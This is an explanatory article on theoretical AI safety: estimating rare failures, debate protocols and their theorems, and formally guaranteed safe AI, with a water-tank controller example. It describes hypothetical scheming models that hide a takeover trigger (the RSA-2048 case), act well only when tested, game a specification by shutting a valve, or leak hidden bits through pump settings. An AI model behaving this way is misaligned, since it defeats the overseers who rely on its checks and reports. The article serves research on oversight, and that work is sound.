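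The matching sampling principle answers part of this objection, because it replaces the question of what a model knows with an error bound. ARC now conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other method of estimation, given the record of how the parameters were chosen. Wu and colleagues call this bold. It would imply that somebody could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without running any games. Chess has exact rules, but for real-world inputs ARC still depends on samples, which Wu and colleagues list as an open challenge. An engineer could have another network generate realistic inputs from random noise, which would specify the input distribution exactly, but the estimate would then be only as good as that network's approximation of real inputs.

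Matolcsi also doubts that the numbers can be estimated at all. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". There are so many unlikely routes to that ending that he can't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. ARC again replies that the estimate doesn't have to be precise in an absolute sense. This is a fair answer for training, since a rough estimate that falls when the model becomes safer is still useful. Matolcsi worries that training against an unreliable estimate would teach the model to lower the estimate without becoming safer.

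His hardest case comes from Paul Christiano, one of ARC's researchers. A scheming model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody can yet factor, and then attempt a takeover. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but no developer can include them in a test. Any distribution of inputs that a developer can construct will give the factors almost no probability, so a correct estimate of the risk on that distribution will be almost zero.

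ARC agrees that this is a problem. It says the search for dangerous inputs must be able to describe distributions that nobody can sample from, such as one that contains the correct factors, and train the model to behave well on them. When Matolcsi wrote, he knew of no proposal for doing this.

Researchers could test this on a small scale. They could build a small network with a trigger, such as an input containing the factors of a number they made by multiplying two secret primes. Entrants would estimate how often the trigger goes off on a distribution the researchers choose. Because the researchers planted the trigger, they would know the right answer without sampling, so the grader could score estimates for events too rare to observe. Entrants would need some record of how the network was built, though, since a well-hidden trigger may be impossible to find from the weights alone.

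## Stating oversight guarantees as theorems

ARC's plan for rare failures assumes that engineers already have a catastrophe detector. Nobody has one for a thousand-page contract or a large change to a company's software, because no reviewer can check every part of it. Scalable oversight includes debate and similar methods for supervising such work. Researchers can state exact theorems about some of these methods, because complexity theorists have studied for decades how a weak verifier can check the claims of a much stronger prover.

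To apply that theory, researchers treat a task as a yes-or-no question about a long computation, such as whether a written review procedure, followed step by step, approves a contract. Some steps are ordinary calculation. Others need a human opinion, such as whether a clause is ambiguous, and are modeled as calls to an oracle that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue about the final answer before a judge who has little time. Researchers look for rules under which the truthful side wins and the judge calls the oracle only a few times. Each of the judge's calls represents a question to a real person, so the number of calls measures how much human work the method needs.

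### Twenty rounds and one checked step

Suppose a computation takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps. Alice claims that it ends in "yes", and Bob disagrees. Alice must write down the computer's complete state halfway through, after step 524,288. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice gives the state in the middle of that half, and they repeat this. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks only that step.

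If Alice is right, she can report the true state every time, and the last step will be correct whichever halves Bob picks. If she is wrong, Bob can run the computation himself and always pick a half that contains an error, so the last step will be wrong. The judge reads 20 intermediate states and asks a person at most one question.

The judge never looks at the other million or so steps, but has reason to trust them because Bob had every incentive to point out a mistake and could have found one. Much of the later theory deals with cases where Bob cannot find the mistake.

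### Debate with unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. To study which questions a debate could settle, the paper replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H. Alone, H can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one AI system, Alice, proposes an answer and H checks it, they can handle NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates. If a second system, Bob, may reply, Alice wins when she has a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to this condition.

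"AI safety via debate" proves that when the number of rounds in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there exists" and "for all" conditions, which correspond to the two debaters' turns.

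For example, Alice might claim to know exactly how many primes have at most 100 binary digits. Checking this directly would mean testing about 10³⁰ numbers. In a debate, Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, Bob disputes one of the counts, and after about 100 rounds the judge tests a single number.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the computation involves no randomness. If a simulation has random steps, a dishonest Alice could choose the random outcomes herself so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy. They based their practical case on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this holds for human judges.

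### Debaters with limited computing power

A theorem that lets the honest side use unlimited computation has little bearing on real AI systems, which have limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) required the honest debater to win using roughly as much computation as the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. They stated this as two conditions on the debaters, Alice and Bob. Completeness means that when the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the true answer is "no", an honest Bob ensures that the judge believes Alice with probability at most s. The number c must be above one half, and s below it.

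For an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, they proved that debate can settle any computation of T steps with a fixed number of oracle calls by the judge, however large T is. Each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The halving protocol achieves this if the computation uses little memory. A simpler protocol achieves it regardless of memory use. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge reads only the few symbols that step depends on.

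People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next answer is "yes". If Bob accepts her figure, a random number that neither of them controls decides the answer with that probability, and the computation continues. If he objects, the debate stops, and the judge asks the oracle the disputed question many times. Alice wins if her figure is close enough to the share of "yes" answers. In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because she thinks there is a 75% chance that a rater would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that one study.

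Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so the theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz: if every oracle probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. As long as Alice's figures are all nearly right, the debate behaves like the original computation run with a slightly different oracle, and the assumption limits how far the result can move. An honest Alice then wins at least 3/5 of the time when she is right, and a dishonest Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time when she is wrong. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap.

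The assumption rules out some ordinary tasks. Suppose a plan passes only if 1,000 separate judgments all favour it, and each does so with probability 0.9999. The plan passes about 90% of the time. If each probability were lower by 0.001, a change too small for an employer of raters to notice, it would pass about 33% of the time, so K is at least 570. The number of oracle calls grows with K², so asking all 1,000 questions would take far fewer calls here.

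A "constant" number of human judgments can also be very large. The printed protocol sets d = 150K and takes 192 × d² × log 100 samples to settle one objection. With K = 1, that is about 20 million judgments. The constants were probably chosen to keep the proof simple, and a more careful analysis would reduce them, but the theorem guarantees only that the number of judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

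The theorem extends to cases where Alice also proposes the solution, such as a plan with a step-by-step justification. She must then write out an argument complete enough that a person with a lot of time could check all of it.

### Arguments with hidden flaws

Recursive debate, as in the halving example, avoids this problem because the debaters spell out only the part in dispute. But Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a weakness found in experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate.

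They illustrate this with RSA-2048, the unfactored number from Christiano's example of a scheming model. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a fast test which proves that it does, without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could tell which would be well on the way to factoring the number. The same problem recurs each time the argument splits. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains an error somewhere, and the judge sees two long arguments whose checked steps nearly always turn out to be right.

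Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But they could construct hidden-flaw arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and these were hard to tell from honest ones. An honest argument about icebergs had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side. If 60 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 55%.

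They concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. But an AI system may know many things through experience and intuition that it could never present as a checkable argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is. The protocol runs as follows:

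1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into q subclaims whose answers together determine it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A trusted program draws one set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the larger question. Alice gains if the result differs from his earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
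5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat from step 2 until they reach a claim that a person can judge. A human judgment then takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice makes a false argument from ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. In the older protocol, Bob had to pick one to dispute and would be right a tenth of the time. In the newer one, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and the whole argument a probability of zero. If Alice bets that one of the 90% figures is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

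An honest argument can also lose to an estimator who puts small doubts on many subclaims. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the question is what most studies show. Overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. Two could be overturned every time even if each of the eight had only a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all of q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. Mathematical proofs and computer programs often have this form.

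The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debaters break a claim down. First, if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in a stable breakdown, she has a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a small share of questions, whatever Bob does. Second, for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation can keep her average payoff to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. An Alice who is right on 60% of questions therefore earns at most about 60% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest one. The second part doesn't require stability, so when a breakdown is unstable, the protocol may reject a good argument, but the limit on Alice's payoff still holds.

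An honest Alice wins because each round has ρ times the weight of the one before and the last round uses human judgment. A lying Bob must return to the truth at some point, and her gain when he does exceeds all her earlier losses combined. To show that a dishonest Alice gains little, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with crude estimates for Bob. Whenever Alice's choices reveal a systematic difference between his estimates and the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove it. Gradient descent theory limits the number of adjustments needed, and so the computation Bob needs. The theorem guarantees that a good Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

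The protocol helps little with the million-step computation. Each halving requires both halves to be right, so ρ = 2, and 20 halvings make 1/ρ^(d+1) about one in two million. The error η has to be smaller than that for the guarantee to be meaningful, and Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which is at least 4 trillion, or about 4 million times the length of the original computation. The protocol can take less computation than writing out the whole argument only when ρ² is smaller than q, so conclusions must rest on many pieces of evidence, few of them essential. But Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for q = 10. The protocol therefore mitigates the problem of hidden flaws mainly for very large questions with much redundant evidence.

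### Results from 2026

Several papers this year ask how much the judge must read, and whether two debaters are necessary at all.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted the bits of a debate that the judge has to inspect. They found that a number proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. For a question a million bits long, the logarithm is about 20. They also proved that the judge needs at least this many bits, up to a constant factor, if the answer depends on every bit of the question. The count excludes the debaters' work of producing and searching the arguments.

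Classical results in complexity theory let a single untrusted prover convince a weak verifier of very hard statements. They fail when the computation includes calls to an oracle, a black box such as human judgment, which is why the 2023 paper used two competing debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) responds to the objection that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, and gives methods that need only one prover. These methods work when the final answer doesn't change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, or when the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Human judgment is not a polynomial, so the useful condition for oversight is the tolerance for wrong answers. It resembles stability, since both exclude arguments that depend on a few delicate judgments.

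A prover might want to show that a solution is right without revealing it, perhaps because the solution is dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a single prover cannot do this. It also shows that a debate with an efficient opponent reduces to the single-prover case if the opponent and the judge may cooperate, so the same limit applies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) returns to arguments that are stable to different degrees. It gives a new protocol and proves lower bounds showing that no method that treats the oracle as a black box can do substantially better.

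### What Irving proved in Lean

A debate theorem about random oracles was an early alignment theorem with a machine-checked proof. Irving (November 2023) announced the Lean version in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. He called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a "baby step", and his main purpose was to learn the current version of Lean.

The players in the Lean code are Alice, Bob and the judge, Vera. In each step Alice gives a probability. If Bob accepts it, the program draws a random bit. If he rejects it, Vera gives her verdict and the debate ends. Irving defined a type of computation that can query an oracle without containing it, so that the code can count each player's queries. He then stated the K-Lipschitz condition, defined correctness for the protocol, and proved that the protocol is correct.

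According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the formalization focuses on correctness. It doesn't cover memory, counts only oracle calls toward running time, and leaves out the other protocols in the paper it formalizes. Unlike in the paper, the random numbers come from outside instead of from the two debaters, and the Lipschitz condition has to hold only for the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The constants also differ, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean ones if unsure.

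*Outcome indistinguishability* (Irving, May 2025) reports a Lean proof of a theorem close to the one that controls a dishonest Alice in prover-estimator debate. Given the true answers and a class of tests, the proved theorem guarantees that there is a small circuit whose guesses no test in the class can distinguish from the truth by more than ε on average. Irving left out how many samples an algorithm would need to find the circuit, because the debate theorem requires only that one exists.

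The first preprint of the prover-estimator paper defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability. A complete Lean proof would probably have exposed the error, because the original argument could not have passed Lean's kernel. Putting the paper's result about equilibria into Lean would take more groundwork. The pseudonymous lunatic at large complains in *lunatic at large's shortform* that game theory is almost absent from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

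### Asymptotic guarantees

Developers want to know how a trained model will behave, but a debate theorem, even a perfectly checked one, is about a game. To connect the two, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Resolution aim for what they call asymptotic guarantees. Resolution defines one as a guarantee that a training protocol converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to assume something about training, prove safety from that assumption, and then bring real training as close to the assumption as it can, rather than prove a guarantee for neural networks.

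For prover-estimator debate, the central theorem in such an argument describes an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy, Bob replies as well as he can, and each comes within a tolerance α of their best possible payoff. At such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. To guarantee 95% accuracy, ε must be 1%, and α must be below 0.01/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 2 and 20 levels, that limit is about 5 billionths, while a single win in the last round is worth up to 1. The share of questions on which Alice lacks a stable breakdown, or can't answer the subclaims, must be equally small. With five levels, both limits rise to about 1.6 in 10,000, which is still demanding.

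The theorem doesn't imply that training gets this close. In a game where one player picks x to make the product xy small and the other picks y to make it large, the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take gradient steps at the same time with step size s, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + s² each time, so they spiral away from the equilibrium however small the steps are. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about a similar cycle, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins.

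Some learning rules do better because they keep each player's regret low, where regret is how much worse a player did than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When both players in a game like this have low regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) designed a low-regret algorithm for games with a very large number of possible moves, such as games whose moves are sentences. The algorithm relies on an oracle that stands for access to an AI agent. Whether ordinary training of a language model provides anything equivalent is an empirical question.

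Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use Alice's average payoff to check whether training had worked, since an Alice who is often wrong should score below a known threshold. This check works only if Bob plays close to his best reply, because a poorly trained Bob could let a dishonest Alice score well. Developers would therefore also have to show that they could not have trained a stronger Bob.

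The theorems also take human judgment as given. The correct answer is whatever the procedure produces when the oracle answers its questions, so if people systematically misjudge some kind of clause, their mistake becomes part of the correct answer. In the 2023 model, the debaters can also predict human opinions on any question, which may overestimate real debaters. Irving and colleagues raised a more basic doubt, using the example of a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters could narrow the dispute to one small inference, but the judge would still have to check a statement full of unfamiliar terms. If human judges turn out to be unreliable at that, theorems about the rest of the debate would not solve the problem.

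Finally, the guarantee allows errors. If a system makes a million decisions a day and ε is one in a million, the theorem permits about five wrong answers a day, and these could fall on the most important decisions. The guarantee also covers only questions like those used in training. A scheming model would satisfy the theorem and still be dangerous if it behaved well in every debate and recognised when it was no longer in one.

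### Problems ready for other researchers

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute published a list of open problems for its £30 million Alignment Project. One part of the list, *Learning Theory*, includes several problems that follow directly from these weaknesses. Some are still requests for a theory, such as finding a statistic that reveals whether a model is hiding a goal. Others are close to formal targets, but most of them lack a definition or a condition that excludes trivial answers.

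| Problem | What someone still has to fix |
|---|---|
| Find a learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy | The learning rule and a simplified model of the learner |
| Find a computable way of describing possible worlds in which an agent can plan optimally, and compute its expected regret, in time polynomial in the length of the description | How rich the descriptions must be |
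| Let an overseer or debater decline unsafe questions while limiting the total loss to the user | The cost of declining |
| Show that, for a small circuit that can call on learned heuristics, an algorithm can find inputs on which it would behave badly | What "behave badly" means, and what would count as trivial |
| Learn the hidden program that an agent runs internally, using few queries, and bound the resulting errors | The class of possible programs |

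Without the missing conditions, these problems have trivial answers. A language that can describe only one possible world would make planning easy and solve the second problem. An overseer that declines every question would solve the third if declining carried no penalty. Plain gradient steps already fail in the game with x and y, so a solver could settle a carelessly stated version of the learning-rate problem with a one-line counterexample unrelated to debate.

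Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking whether debate still works if the oracle gives wrong answers to a limited number of questions, chosen either at random or by an adversary. This question is probably closer to being ready than any of the others, because Irving's Lean code already defines the oracle, the protocol and what it means for the protocol to be correct. Someone would still need to add a precise limit on the wrong answers and decide whether the debaters know which ones are wrong.

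## Writing a safety specification for an AI system's actions

When an AI system runs a power grid or a water supply, people mainly care what its actions do, whereas theorems about debate concern whether a judge reaches the right answer. A formal safety specification for such a system has to describe mathematically both the acceptable outcomes and the part of the world where they occur.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general scheme for this, which they call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testing can't support strong guarantees, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after the tests. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but with better theory engineers cut the failure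 rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to supply quantitative evidence of safety above some level of risk, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

### The three parts and their levels

The scheme treats the AI system as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the system has observed and done so far. The scheme also includes three other objects.

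- The world model takes the current state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. If the set has one member, the model makes an ordinary probabilistic forecast. If it has many, the modeller is declining to say which of them is right.
- The safety specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number from 0 to 1. The scale has a top so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and gain nothing by pushing further.
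- The verifier takes the same policy and world model and computes or estimates that number. It may return a range.

A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls within limits people chose in advance. A verifier may also keep running and narrow the range of its estimate over time. The formal definition, as printed, reverses this by requiring each later range to contain the earlier ones, which would make the estimate less precise.

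Dalrymple and colleagues add three conditions in words. The specification should express the risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. They then grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it were built.

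| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Randomized tests built from a template |
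| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
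| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Level 5 for the world model suits claims that are purely about a program, such as that a sorting program always returns its input in sorted order. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above. They think level 9 is enough when the proof is formal, because people then have to trust only a proof checker of a few hundred lines.

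The three scales depend on one another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model shows only that the system behaves well inside a simulator nobody understands. One system can also mix levels, using rigorous models of its own sensors and looser models of the people around it.

### A controller for a water tank

A small example shows what a solver would have to prove. An AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. Once a minute it chooses how much to add, from 0 to 6 centimetres of depth in whole centimetres, and the town draws some water out. If x is the level, u the amount pumped in and d the amount drawn, the next level is

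x + u − d

The specification is that the level always stays between 100 and 500 centimetres. The world model states that the town draws 2, 3 or 4 centimetres each minute, in any order. It gives no probabilities, so it stands for a whole set of possible worlds, and the specification must hold in the worst of them. If π(x) is the amount the controller pumps when the level is x, the proof obligation is:

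for every x from 100 to 500 and every d in {2, 3, 4}, 100 ≤ x + π(x) − d ≤ 500

If this is true and the tank starts within the range, it is still within the range a minute later and, by the same argument, after every later minute. So checking a single minute is enough. There are 401 levels and three values of d, which makes 1,203 cases for a computer to check. Any pump setting is safe between 104 and 496 centimetres, so the choice matters only near the edges. At 100 the pump must add at least 4, and at 500 it may add at most 2.

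A large neural network that also reads weather forecasts and electricity prices has far too many possible inputs to check in this way. Engineers can instead put a gatekeeper between the network and the pump. The gatekeeper is a short program that lets a proposed setting through only if it keeps the next level in range for every permitted d. Otherwise it applies a fallback, which is to pump at full power below 300 centimetres and switch off at 300 or above. The fallback meets the proof obligation, so the engineers can prove the specification for the gatekeeper without examining the network. The result holds whatever the network proposes, even if the network is scheming. The design doesn't require formal reasoning about the weights of a large model, which critics often say nobody can do.

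The specification could still become trivial to satisfy if the engineers fit a valve that lets the AI system cut off the town's supply. The system could then fill the tank halfway, shut everything off and satisfy the specification forever. The engineers would need a second requirement, about delivering water.

### One failure in a million hours

Real pumps break, so an engineer would normally prove a bound on the probability of failure. Suppose the bound is that in each hour the level leaves its range with probability at most one in a million. The chance that this happens in at least one of 10,000 hours, which is about 14 months, is no more than the sum of the hourly chances:

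10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1%

The sum is valid even if failures share a cause and tend to happen together. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a proved specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which here also limits the failure risk to just under 1%. Across 1,000 such tanks, the same bound allows an average of ten failures in that time.

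Someone has to measure the numbers that go into such a proof. If an engineer watches a pump for T hours without a failure, standard statistics lets them conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. To support a rate of one in a million per hour, they need about 3 million hours of failure-free records, or about 340 years of running one pump.

The 1% bound also depends on the world model being complete. Suppose a water main bursts about once every five years and drains 10 centimetres a minute from the tank. The pump adds at most 6, so a tank at 300 centimetres drops out of its range in under an hour, whatever the controller does. The chance of at least one burst in 10,000 hours is about 20%. The proof is still correct for a model without bursts, and any proof checker will accept it, but the 1% bound doesn't apply to the real tank. Under the third of the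 conditions given in words, this system was never guaranteed safe, but no program can check that condition, because no program has a list of everything the modeller left out.

If an engineer remembers to include burst mains in the model, no proof exists. At 100 centimetres, the pump would have to add 10 centimetres, which it can't do. This failure is useful because it shows that the town needs a stronger pump or an automatic valve.

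Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor for disturbances that nobody thought of. The monitor compares what happens with what is possible under the world model. A monitor on the tank would calculate from the first minute's readings that the town had drawn 10 centimetres, which is impossible under the model, and could hand control to a backup system that closes the outlet. A self-driving car's backup must be able to stop the car safely, because just switching off the controller would be dangerous. Engineers can also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before each renewal.

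### Dickson's objection and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone will get strong guarantees about the physical world soon. He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that the step from symbols to physical things is always an approximation. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they did not prove anything about the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that puts software at about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash either, though such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

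Dickson expects the most important threats to be the most difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system that would verify that the risk of harm from making a given DNA sequence is below a conservative bound. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state, and Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

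Dickson also disagrees with advocates who hope that AI will do much of the modelling. He thinks AI systems at the level of human experts would not be enough, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on these models, and that help from stronger systems would come too late. He also objects that a buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer would have to take the machine apart to tell whether it matches the one in the proof.

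Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, answers that a model can be right without being exact. A safety proof may need only a model which predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without forecasting its exact value. The tank's model works like this, since it never predicts how much water people will use. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning that the futures it allows include the real one.

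For viruses, Ammann proposes replacing the simulated body with a much narrower test of whether any protein the virus makes can get it into a human cell. A computer would model each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pairing would let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is too hard for current methods. For the machine on the bench, she suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

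This answers the demand for an exact simulation but only partly answers the worry about leaving something out. Dickson points out that a DNA sequence can also do harm when inserted directly into a person's cells, and a model of viral entry omits that route just as the tank's model omits burst mains. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes a proposal that avoids modeling the biology. A safety board would list permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could write that specification now, but it would rely entirely on the board to list only harmless sequences.

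Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that frightening scenarios about AI involve systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible if the danger is real. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every way things could go wrong, and people might not be able to read an AI system's own model. The second reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least writes them down. This is true, and it is the best argument for the framework. Tests still have one advantage here, because a real town's records include burst mains whether or not anyone thought to model them.

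The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Dickson allows that engineers may get guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, and argues that guarantees over short periods are good enough. In one design she cites, an advanced controller runs only as long as a simple backup controller could return the system to safety, so engineers need to look only a couple of steps ahead.

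Researchers still disagree about which tasks this approach covers. One critic, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, complained that advocates talk about simple, closed settings when asked whether it is feasible, and about dangerous near-future AI when asked why it matters. The same critic thought that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems mistaken, because the proof applies to a model of the world, and the monitor is there to detect when the real world departs from that model. But the word "guaranteed" makes the mistake easy to make, and even some people who work on the approach regard it as one layer of protection among several.

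### Harm through human psychology

The hardest case to specify is an AI system that harms people by talking to them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the system *believes* to be harmful would require a way to read its beliefs, which is close to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that ARC could not state formally. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned phrases, tends to fail once a capable system optimizes against it.

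After Ammann published her reply, another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The framework usually handles people by allowing for every behaviour in some broad class, as the tank's model does with water use. This seems to fail for conversation. If the model allows for everything a person might do after reading a message, nearly any message could be followed by something terrible, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every message. If the model allows for less, a persuasive system may find a reaction the modellers left out.

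Ammann does not claim to solve this. She says the approach suits problems like managing a power grid or a supply chain but is poorly suited to chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. To guard against manipulation, she would keep a dangerous system from communicating freely with people and let it submit only solutions to formal problems, with proofs. Where possible, the proof would also show that the solution is unique. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so it could send at most one bit of information.

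Where a problem has many acceptable solutions, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice among them can carry. Over most of the tank's range, all seven pump settings are safe, so a scheming controller could send log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits a minute to anyone who reads the log. That is roughly 500 bytes a day, enough for a short paragraph. A gatekeeper that accepted only the setting closest to a fixed schedule would close this channel, but the town would then not need the AI system.

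The commenter anticipated this kind of answer and asked what fraction of economically valuable work it would allow. Ammann replied, without giving a figure, that many useful tasks have well-understood science behind them and that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage. An automated alignment researcher's work would mostly fall outside those tasks if it included explaining ideas to people and persuading them.

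### What ARIA set out to do, and what it changed

ARIA, the British research agency, has tried to put the framework into practice with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the framework's first author, designed the programme and set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). One group of teams would build mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI systems to use them. A third would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. By April 2025 the third group included nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Successful demonstrations were meant to persuade people that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

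The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped the second part just before applications closed for an £18 million award to train specialized systems. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon have the needed skills. He had already concluded that he would probably choose no winner. The programme focused on the tools instead and extended them from controlling physical systems to checking software and hardware. The first demonstration he had in mind was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

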